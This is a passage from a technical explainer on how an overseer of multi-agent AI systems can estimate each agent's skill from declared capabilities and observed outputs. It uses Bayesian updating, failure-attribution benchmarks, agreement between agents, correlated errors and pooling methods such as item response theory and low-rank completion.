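Asking the agents helped more than improving the descriptions did. But with short descriptions, asking increased the time for the whole test from 106 to 567 seconds and more than doubled the number of input tokens. The researchers expect that reusing earlier choices would reduce both, but they ran the test without that feature.

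For the accuracy figures, a choice counted as correct if the question reached the department it was written for, so the test measured who held the relevant documents, not who gave good answers. The test also assumed that agents would cooperate. An agent that always said it could help would get more work than it should, and the orchestrator might keep sending that agent similar questions, because in the published procedure the orchestrator stores its choice before seeing the answer.

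### Turning a claim into a starting estimate

An overseer can give a declaration partial weight by treating it as a prior, which is a belief held before seeing the evidence, and deciding in advance how many observations it should count for.

Suppose a provider states in its agent's card that the agent succeeds at 90% of tax tasks, and the overseer gives this claim the weight of 10 observations. The overseer then starts as if it had already seen the agent succeed 9 times and fail once. Statisticians write this starting belief as Beta(9,1), a distribution over the agent's possible success rates with an average of 90%.

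The overseer then sees the agent attempt eight tax tasks, of which four succeed and four fail. It adds these to the starting counts and gets Beta(13,5). The new estimate is

(9 + 4) / (10 + 8) = 13/18 ≈ 72%.

This lies between the 90% that the provider claimed and the 50% that the overseer saw. It is closer to the claim because 10 imagined observations still outweigh 8 real ones. With a different weight, the same eight tasks would lead to a different estimate:

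| Weight given to the 90% claim | Estimate after 4 successes in 8 tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 observations | 58% |
| 10 observations | 72% |
| 100 observations | 87% |

The weight should depend on what supports the claim. A bare entry in a skills list might count as one or two observations, and because it contains no number, the overseer's builders would also have to choose the starting rate. Results from an independent test should count for more. This fits the radio experiments, in which written information about people's skills worked well when it came from someone who had observed them. But a test with 500 tasks should rarely count as 500 observations, because its tasks may have been easier than the firm's own.

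A low weight only lets the overseer correct an inflated claim faster. If it knows that providers tend to exaggerate, it should also lower the starting rate. For example, if agents with similar claims have succeeded about 70% of the time, the overseer could start from Beta(7,3). After the same eight tasks, its estimate would be 11/18, or about 61%.

The results on the eight tasks are also evidence about the provider. If the agent really succeeded 90% of the time and the tasks were independent, it would do this badly in only about one in 200 sets of eight. The provider probably overstated the agent's ability or tested it on quite different tasks. Either way, the overseer should give less weight to the card's other claims, including those about skills it has not yet seen the agent use.

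### Domains where the overseer has seen nothing

Declared capabilities are most useful where the overseer has no observations. At first, every entry in its directory of which agent knows what is in this position. Later, the entries for newly added agents are, as are those for domains where work rarely comes up.

Even unreliable declarations can help a great deal. Suppose the firm gets its first question about maritime insurance, and only 2 of its 20 agents can answer it. An overseer that picks at random has a 10% chance of choosing one of them. If four agents list maritime insurance on their cards, including the two capable ones, picking at random among those four raises the chance to 50%, even though half of the claims are false.

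The experiment by Trombino and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Given short, generic descriptions of seven agents, an orchestrator chose the right one 43.6% of the time. That is poor for a finished system, but about three times the 14% expected from choosing at random.

In a domain with no observations, though, the weight given to a claim affects only the recorded uncertainty, not the estimate. A 90% claim gives an entry of 0.9 whether the overseer treats it as worth 2 observations or 100. If an error in the tax filing would cost $10,000, an entry of 0.9 implies an expected loss of $1,000, but the expected loss is $3,000 if the agent really succeeds only 70% of the time. The overseer can reasonably use the card to choose an agent for the filing, but it should still have someone check the result.

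## What a single observed output says about the agent that produced it

In the example of the eight tax tasks, the overseer knew how each task had turned out and assumed the agent had done the work itself. It rarely knows this much about an output it happens to see. Suppose agent 7 returns a short memo on whether a client can deduct a home office, and the overseer knows nothing yet about agent 7's skill in tax law, so the entry for that skill starts at 1/2. Like the scores in the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the entry would rise to 2/3 after a correct memo or fall to 1/3 after a wrong one.

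Those figures apply when the overseer knows whose work the memo is, which domain it belongs to, how hard the question was, how much help the agent had and whether the answer is right. If the overseer is unsure about any of these, it should usually change its estimate of the agent by less.

### Whose mistake it was

An orchestrator can normally identify which sub-agent sent it a message because the log records the name. Errors are harder to trace when several sub-agents work on one job. If five of them contribute to a report that is wrong, the log shows who wrote each part, but not whose mistake made the report wrong.

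*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for testing whether language models can identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. It contains 184 logs of failed jobs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labeled each log with the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labeling took them about 84 hours in all, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

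Most of the logs have at most 10 steps and come from teams that an algorithm assembled. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose agents browse the web and read files, and some run to 130 steps. In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2%.

Accuracy has risen a good deal since then. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues) raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long logs from 8.8% to 27.8% by having it list suspicious steps before choosing one. Three papers from October 2026 report the latest results. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues) simply prompted recent models. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues) had GPT-4o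 trace how errors spread from step to step. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang) used a model called Jev to check how each agent used the information it received.

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reading the whole log (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
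| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o tracing errors (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Jev checking handoffs (Guo and colleagues) | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |

The 82.1% score is uncertain because Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, where a single log would change the score by almost four points. Still, a good overseer can now name the responsible agent in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of failures, and the exact step in a third to a half.

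These scores also depend on the labels, which are open to dispute. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had three experts judge every step of 289 logs. In up to about 60% of cases, the experts disagreed about where the failure arose. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. Some answers that count as mistakes on Who&When are therefore probably defensible.

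Researchers can avoid such disputes by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a later benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying part of a successful run and then inserting an error. Guo and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.9% of Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, compared with 31.0% of those that failed naturally. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, so the higher figure is a poor guide to how well an overseer would do in ordinary work.

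Accuracy also depends on what the overseer can see. The Who&When logs contain what agents wrote but not the inputs they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such logs. In the paper's own set of 220 failures, a model with the complete record named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. An orchestrator that receives only final messages would have even less information.

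One advantage of a directory over these benchmarks is that it does not require a single culprit. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checking agent misses it. Under the Who&When rule, the research agent is responsible, while under Chen and colleagues' rule the checking agent is, because it could still have saved the job. An overseer with a directory can lower the research agent's entry for research and the checking agent's entry for checking.

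A single output can also show that an agent did its part correctly when the team failed. Guo and colleagues describe a team looking for the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. The code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The agent that wrote the code should still be credited with a success.

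When the overseer is unsure who made a mistake, it can weight the update by its confidence. Suppose it is 70% sure that agent 7 was responsible for a failed tax report, and the entry stands at 1/2. If agent 7 was responsible, the entry should fall to 1/3, and if not, it should stay where it is. The new estimate is

0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.38.

### The domain and the difficulty of the task

The overseer must also decide which column of the directory the output belongs in. Suppose agent 7's tax memo states the law correctly but adds up the client's expenses wrongly. If the overseer uses its directory to assign whole tasks, it can reasonably record a failure in tax law, because it needs to predict whether agent 7 will produce correct tax memos. If it uses the directory to decide which parts of a memo to check, it should record the failure under arithmetic. To do that, it has to find the step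 where agent 7 made the mistake, and even the best methods in the table often identify the wrong step.

The difficulty of the task affects how much a success or failure means. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be an expert or a novice in a domain, and the overseer sees it attempt one task:

| Task | Success rate of experts | Success rate of novices | Chance it is an expert after a success | Chance after a failure |
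|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| Hard | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

An overseer learns almost nothing about an agent from its success on an easy task, because nearly every agent would have succeeded. Failure on an easy task is strong evidence that the agent lacks the relevant knowledge. On a hard task, success is more informative than failure. An overseer that counts every success equally ignores this and will overrate agents that mostly get easy work.

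Some tasks are impossible, and failing one reveals nothing about the agent. The experts who labeled Who&When sometimes had to visit websites to find out whether an agent had overlooked a piece of information or the site had never contained it. Language models can be biased when they make this distinction. *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of failed software tasks, found that weaker models too often blamed the task and constructed plausible defenses of the agent. A directory that relied on such a model would overrate agents that fail.

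### How much was the agent's own work

Suppose agent 7's memo quotes the correct rule on home offices. The agent may have learned the rule in training, looked it up with a search tool, read it in a document the orchestrator attached, or taken it from a teammate's draft. The memo could look the same in all four cases.

How the overseer should treat this help depends on whether the agent will have it next time. The directory's entries describe an agent with its usual instructions and tools, so if agent 7 always has access to a tax database, its entry measures the agent with that database but without any document that the orchestrator attached to this one task. The overseer should still record where the answer came from if it can, because a success that relied on the database will not predict much if the database goes offline.

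Guidance makes a task easier, so the overseer learns less from a success. If the orchestrator's instructions quote the relevant rule and explain how to apply it, an expert might succeed 95% of the time and a novice 90%. A success would then raise the chance that the agent is an expert from 50% to 51%. The agent has shown that it can follow instructions written by someone who knows tax law, so the orchestrator can't count on agent 7 to answer an unfamiliar tax question without guidance.

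Teammates can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from a clean copy of the software, but only 36.5% when they started from code left by earlier repairs. An overseer that saw only the repairs to already altered code would underestimate how well the agents could do from a clean copy.

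Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone reading a finished log cannot distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The same reasoning applies to successes. To learn whether the attached document mattered, someone would have to rerun agent 7 from just before it wrote its memo, with the document removed.

When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved copies of a test environment, the copies agreed with each other but often behaved differently from the original run, because nobody had saved the random number generator's state. With a high rate of simulated tool failures, this happened in 20 of 24 cases. Restoring the generator's state removed the differences.

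A monitor cannot order such a rerun, because the rerun is a probe. Without one, the overseer can at least keep separate counts for work done with and without special help.

### Judging an answer without a key

The overseer has no list of correct answers to the firm's tax questions, but it can judge the memo itself, wait to see what happens, or compare the memo with other agents' answers.

If the overseer judges by its own knowledge, its mistakes limit what it can learn. Suppose it answers 70% of yes/no tax questions correctly and marks an agent right whenever their answers match. A perfect agent would score only 70%, so the overseer would think it mediocre. An agent that is right 90% of the time would score 66% if its errors were independent of the overseer's, since the two would agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 of the questions.

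In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to grade others on multiple-choice questions. Each judge underrated models that were more accurate than itself. It also overrated less accurate ones, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had chosen the same wrong answer. The overrating was worst for models from the judge's own company or family. An overseer built on the same model as its sub-agents is therefore likely to overrate them.

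Some outputs are easier to check than to produce. An overseer that could not have written a program can still run it and see whether it passes its tests. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested judges that could run code and read error logs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best judge scored 0.833 against human labels, compared with 0.929 for people against each other. Tax memos rarely come with tests, but a judge can check their arithmetic and confirm that the rules they cite exist.

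An overseer should not assume that an answer is right just because the log shows that another agent checked it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 ways multi-agent systems go wrong, including missing verification and incorrect verification.

Downstream results are stronger evidence. The tax authority may reject the deduction, or a customer may return with the same complaint. But these results can take months, and many errors never come to light. A colleague may correct a bad memo before it does any harm, and a filing that includes a good memo may fail for another reason.

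Knowing the correct answer to a failed task only partly helps identify the agent responsible. When Chen and colleagues gave their model the correct final answer to each failed task, its accuracy in naming that agent rose from 59.1% to 65.9%.

An overseer should not count an output as correct just because nobody found an error in it. Suppose its entry for agent 7 starts at 90% correct, with the weight of 10 observations, and it then sees 20 memos that nobody checks. If it counts all 20 as correct because nothing looked wrong, the entry rises to 29/30, or about 97%, and appears well supported, even though the 20 added observations mostly repeat the overseer's earlier opinion.

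### What agreement between agents can reveal

Under certain assumptions, an overseer can use agreement among three agents to work out how accurate each one is without knowing any correct answers, even though two agents can agree and both be wrong.

Suppose the agents answer many of the same yes/no questions. Agent *i* is right with probability *p_i*, whether the true answer is yes or no, and the agents' errors are independent. Agents *i* and *j* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

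agreement = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j) = 1 − p_i − p_j + 2p_i p_j.

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives an expression that factors neatly:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1).

The quantity 2p − 1 measures how far an agent is above chance, from 0 for an agent that flips a coin to 1 for an agent that is always right. Two agents give only one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough to solve for both, while three agents give three equations with three unknowns.

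For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, agents 1 and 3 on 66%, and agents 2 and 3 on 62%. Writing *s* for 2p − 1, the overseer gets

- s₁s₂ = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- s₁s₃ = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
- s₂s₃ = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So s₁ = 0.8, which means agent 1 is right 90% of the time. Then s₂ = 0.6 and s₃ = 0.4, so agents 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

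The only other solution that gives the same rates of agreement has all three values of *s* negative, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. To rule it out, the overseer must know or assume that at least one agent beats chance. One agent is enough because all three products are positive, which means the values of *s* all have the same sign.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. It estimates a separate rate for each kind of error and works when questions have more than two possible answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites it as an early example of estimating error rates from agreement alone, and notes that such methods typically assume independent errors.

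Once the overseer has these accuracies, it can judge a single answer better than a majority vote would. Suppose agent 1 answers yes to a new question and agents 2 and 3 answer no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of yes are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.96,

or a probability of about 49%. A majority vote would record a failure for agent 1, but the question is really a toss-up. If all three agents had said yes, the probability would be almost 99%.

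### When agents share their mistakes

The calculation fails badly if the agents' errors are not independent. Suppose agent 3 starts copying every answer from agent 2. The two now agree on every question, and each agrees with agent 1 on 74% of questions. The same equations then give agents 2 and 3 an accuracy of 100%, and agent 1, which is still the best of the three, 74%.

Less copying also does damage, as do errors that two models share because of similar training. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two agents are wrong together. If their error rates are e_i and e_j, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

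chance that both are wrong = e_i e_j + ρ√(e_i(1 − e_i) e_j(1 − e_j)).

For agents 2 and 3, with error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, a correlation of 0.3 raises this chance from 6% to 11.5%. They now agree on 73% of questions instead of 62%, although neither has become more accurate. The table shows the accuracies that the overseer would calculate in each case:

| What happens between agents 2 and 3 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
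|---|---|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Their errors have a correlation of 0.3 | 79% | 92% | 78% |
| Agent 3 copies half of its answers from agent 2 | 78% | 93% | 86% |
| Agent 3 copies all of its answers from agent 2 | 74% | 100% | 100% |

In every row, agent 1's true accuracy is 90% and agent 2's is 80%. Copying makes agent 3 more accurate, but only up to 80%. In every row except the first, the overseer would send its hardest questions to agent 2 when it should send them to agent 1.

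Evidence suggests that language models often share errors. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

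*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger effect in a test of legal knowledge, where models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not be used to identify which one.

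These studies mostly measure whether models choose the same wrong option. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same, so the relevant measure is how often both models are wrong at once. Gorbett and colleagues measured this for 15 openly available models that judged whether claims were true. They found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.4, so the 0.3 in the table is realistic. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

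Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activations in two ways. With one method, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. The two models' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they were related.

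Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error.

This test misses models that are consistently wrong. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true one. The overseer can be certain of 6 shared errors, but the other 4 look just like correct answers. The overseer would also usually have to ask the second question on purpose, since ordinary work rarely produces such pairs.

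### Fluent and confident answers

An overseer that cannot judge an answer's content may rely on how the answer reads. People do this too, as in studies where groups took their most talkative members for experts.

Fluent technical writing is some evidence of a person's knowledge, because people usually need years in a field to learn to write that way. A language model can write fluently about tax law whether or not it has the law right. If 98% of its correct memos and 96% of its wrong ones read well, good prose raises the odds that a memo is correct by only about 2%. A tax expert would notice if a memo cited a repealed rule, but an overseer that knows less tax law than the agent that wrote it sees only the qualities that correct and wrong memos share.

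In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) studied groups of language models that discussed questions and revised their answers. An agent's influence depended mainly on its confidence relative to the others. This helps a group when the most confident agent is also the most likely to be right. When agents are confident and wrong, the group can do worse than if every agent had a fixed weight.

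An agent's stated certainty is informative to an overseer only if the agent claims certainty at different rates when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose agent 7 says it is certain in 90% of its correct memos and 30% of its wrong ones. A claim of certainty then triples the odds that a memo is right. If agent 12 says it is certain in 90% of both, the claim doesn't change the odds. To tell these agents apart, the overseer needs to check some of their memos in another way, and this is hardest in the domains it knows least about.

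### From one memo to one update

The overseer can now return to agent 7's memo on home offices. The log shows that agent 7 wrote it, and the task clearly belongs to tax law. The overseer cannot fully judge the answer, but the cited rule exists and another agent built on a different model reached the same conclusion. It puts the chance that the memo is correct at 75%. If it knew that agent 7 had worked alone, the entry would move from 0.5 to

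0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 ≈ 0.58.

But the orchestrator attached a guide to home-office deductions. If the guide settled the question, the memo is no evidence of agent 7's own ability, and the estimate stays at 0.5. An overseer that gives this an even chance would set the new estimate halfway between 0.5 and 0.58, at about 0.54. This is about a quarter of the increase it would have made, to 0.67, if it were certain that agent 7 had written the memo alone and got it right.

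## How many outputs a reliable directory entry needs

A single memo hardly changed agent 7's tax entry. An overseer needs many outputs before it can rely on an entry, and how many depends on how the entry will be used. For now, this section assumes that the overseer can always tell whether an output was good and sees a fair sample of each agent's work. Neither is usually true, so in practice it will need more outputs.

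### Updating an entry

When the overseer combined a provider's claim with eight tax tasks, it simply added the successes and failures to the two counts of a Beta distribution. This works because the density of Beta(a, b) at a success rate θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and an agent with that success rate produces *s* successes and *f* failures with a probability proportional to θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution:

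Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f).

The overseer only has to store two counts per entry. An empty entry, with every success rate equally likely, starts as Beta(1,1).

Suppose agent 7 then succeeds at five tax tasks out of five. Its entry becomes Beta(6,1), which has a mean of 6/7, or about 0.86. The probability that its true success rate is below θ is θ⁶. Setting θ⁶ = 0.05 gives θ ≈ 0.61, so even after a perfect record there is still a 5% chance that the agent's true success rate is below about 61%.

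The range narrows slowly as outputs accumulate. This is what happens to the entry of an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks:

| Outputs seen | Successes | Estimate | Range with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.86 |

The more familiar way to calculate such a range assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and it is unreliable with so little data. For five successes in five tasks, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, which implies certainty that the agent never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval for language model tests. With small samples, only the Wilson interval and Bayesian intervals like those in the table contained the true value about as often as they should.

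### Telling two agents apart

To choose between two agents, the overseer needs to know which one is better, and this usually takes more data than finding out that one of them is fairly good. Suppose it wants a significance level of 5%, so that it would report a difference between two equally good agents only 5% of the time. It also wants 80% power, which means it would detect a real difference 80% of the time. If the agents' true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of outputs it needs from each is approximately

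n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 comes from the two error rates the overseer has chosen.

| True success rates | Outputs needed from each agent |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | about 29 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | about 196 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | about 290 |

The gap between the agents has the largest effect on the number of outputs needed because the formula squares it. Detecting a gap one-third as wide takes nine times as many outputs, before accounting for the change in the numerator.

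The overseer would need fewer outputs if both agents did the same tasks, since neither could then look better by getting easier ones. If the two agents' successes had a correlation of 0.5, about 147 shared tasks would be enough to tell a success rate of 0.8 from one of 0.7. But a firm has little reason to give every job to two agents.

### 3,000 outputs for 600 entries

Suppose the overseer of the 20 agents and 30 domains has seen 3,000 outputs. That is an average of five for each of the 600 entries, the same number as in agent 7's perfect record. The overseer would need 29 outputs per entry, or 17,400 in total, to tell a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.6 throughout the directory, even if the work were spread evenly. It would need about 174,000 to tell 0.8 from 0.7.

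Less common domains are much worse off. A domain with 1% of the traffic gets about 30 of the 3,000 outputs, or 1.5 per agent if the agents share the work equally. Each output then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of belonging to a particular agent's entry in that domain, so the chance that the entry is still empty is

(1 − 1/2,000)^3,000 ≈ 22%.

Typically, four or five of the 20 agents would have no observed outputs in that domain, and another six or seven would have only one. The overseer would have to see about 58,000 outputs in total to average 29 per agent in that domain.

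With so few outputs per entry, some agents will also look good by luck. If all 20 agents succeeded at 60% of tasks in some domain, and each did five, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one had a perfect record. An overseer that picked the agent with the best record would be picking one that was no better than the others.

One remedy is to use broader domains. Merging the 30 domains into 10 would give each entry an average of 15 outputs, but an entry for "law" could not show that an agent is good at tax and bad at maritime insurance. Pooling is a compromise in which the overseer keeps the narrow domains but also uses evidence from other entries when estimating each one.

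### Starting from an agent's record elsewhere

The simplest kind of pooling replaces the uniform starting point with the agent's results in other domains. Suppose agent 7's success rates average 0.75 across domains. How much this should count in a new domain depends on how uneven the agent is. If *m* is the average and *v* is the variance of its true success rates between domains, the average should have a weight, measured in observations, of

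weight = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

| Standard deviation of agent 7's true success rates | Weight of its average | Entry after five successes in five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74 observations | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 18 observations | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 4 observations | 0.89 |

Five successes in a domain change the estimate of agent 7's success rate there a great deal if its abilities vary a lot between domains, but hardly at all if it is about equally good at everything. Statisticians call a model that works this way hierarchical, because the success rates in individual domains come from a higher-level distribution that the overseer also has to estimate. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version for several models and several tasks.

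*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested a related method on four small language models. The method combined each model's average on a topic with a prediction from a regression that also used its results on other topics. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the topic averages alone, or a typical error about 16% lower. The combined estimates depended mostly on the regression for topics with 15 or fewer questions, and stayed close to the model's own average for topics with plenty of data.

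What the overseer pools toward also matters a lot. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, using about 27 graded answers for each. Plain averages had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and pulling them toward the overall average barely helped. The error fell to 5.9 points when the researchers also used earlier models' success rates on the same questions and let related task types inform one another. Doubling the number of graded answers would have reduced the error by about as much. An overseer could do something similar by recording how hard each domain is for agents in general.

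The second test looks more like an overseer's directory. It had 63 entries, one for each combination of 21 language models and three types of conversation, and users rated the responses from 1 to 100. With about 108 ratings per entry, plain averages had a typical error of 2.5 points. The best method reduced this to 1.5 by adding an AI judge's scores and features of the conversations, such as response length. In one sample, it narrowed the 95% intervals for the quarter of entries with the fewest ratings from 15 points to 7.

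### Giving each agent an ability and each domain a difficulty

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates how able a test taker is from how hard the questions are. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a test taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

For example, an agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Other versions also let some questions separate strong and weak test takers more sharply than others.

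Once researchers know how difficult each question was for earlier test takers, they can estimate a new test taker's ability from a few answers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does this for language models. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues found in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 carefully chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on a test of about 14,000.

An overseer could apply the same idea to whole domains, giving each agent an ability and each domain a difficulty. It would then have to estimate 50 numbers instead of 600, and 3,000 outputs would provide about 60 for each. It could also fill empty entries. If agent 7 has an ability of 1.5 and maritime insurance has a difficulty of 0.5, the overseer can estimate the agent's chance of success there at 73% without having seen any of its work in that domain.

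Outputs from many domains are especially useful for estimating a general ability. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed about 30,000 runs by AI agents on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably the results would rank models across different kinds of task. For the same number of tasks, they projected a reliability of 0.44 if all came from one benchmark and 0.75 if they came from all nine.

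A single ability score is limited because it ranks the agents in the same order in every domain. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that two models with similar overall performance may be good at different groups of questions. An overseer that used only the Rasch model would recommend the same agent for everything and have little use for a directory.

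### Low-rank completion

Low-rank completion lets agents have different strengths, but assumes that a few underlying factors explain most of them. A rank-2 version calculates each entry as

entry = overall level + agent's offset + domain's offset + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂,

where a₁ and a₂ describe the agent, and d₁ and d₂ describe the domain. If the second factor measured skill with code, for instance, d₂ would be high for database repair and an agent with a high a₂ would get a better estimate there. The method finds these numbers from the filled entries and uses them to calculate the empty ones. It does not need to know in advance what the factors mean.

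*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores. Two factors described the scores well. The first was general capability, and the second separated coding and long-document work from web research and competition mathematics. When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, their method, BenchPress, predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points out of 100. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

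They also predicted scores for 27 models, using only data from models released earlier and a few known scores for each new model. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the calculation counted the known scores as predictions with no error.

A known score in that table is also much better evidence than an overseer's typical entry, since a benchmark score usually summarizes many answers rather than five. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, tested something closer to an overseer's situation. Each model answered only one or eight questions per task, and different models answered different questions. The researchers' method compares models by how they answer similar questions, then estimates a model's score from the five models most like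 it. The table shows the average error on two collections of benchmarks, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| How the score was estimated | First collection, 1 answer | First collection, 8 answers | Second collection, 1 answer | Second collection, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own average | 0.292 | 0.092 | 0.224 | 0.081 |
| Item response theory | 0.348 | 0.343 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
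| Similar models | 0.137 | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Own average and similar models combined | 0.126 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.050 |

With one answer per entry, using similar models cut the error by more than half. With eight answers, the benefit was smaller, and on the first collection a model's own average was better than the estimate from similar models. Combining the average with the estimate worked best in every case.

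Item response theory did badly on the first collection, where eight answers were hardly better than one. The models had no shared block of questions from which to estimate difficulty. An overseer would have the same problem if it tried to estimate the difficulty of tasks that only one agent does. Shared questions do not always solve this problem. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026), item response theory worked well for law, medicine and mathematics but did much worse than other methods for translation.

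Helm and colleagues also estimated entries for which a model had given no answers. With only 10 models and half of the entries missing, the average error on the first collection was 0.139 for low-rank completion and 0.120 when they combined it with their own method. With 80% missing, the errors rose to 0.208 and 0.172. Such estimates are a useful starting point, but an overseer should record them with a wide range.

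The researchers suggest that their method could monitor groups of agents from the varied interactions they naturally produce, without asking every agent the same questions. This is very close to learning from incidental exposure. But in their tests they removed data at random, and the gaps in an overseer's records are rarely random.

### Unusual agents

Pooling works because most agents are fairly predictable from their other results or from similar agents. It fails for agents that can't be predicted this way, and those may be the ones an overseer most needs to know about.

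Suppose agent 12 succeeds about half the time in most domains but 95% of the time in maritime insurance. If the overseer gives the average of 0.5 a weight of 20 observations and then sees three successes in three maritime tasks, the entry rises only to

(10 + 3) / (20 + 3) ≈ 0.57.

An ordinary agent with an entry of 0.7 would still look better than agent 12. If agent 12 succeeded at its true rate, it would need about 16 maritime tasks to raise its entry above 0.7, but an overseer that always chose the agent with the highest entry would never assign it those tasks.

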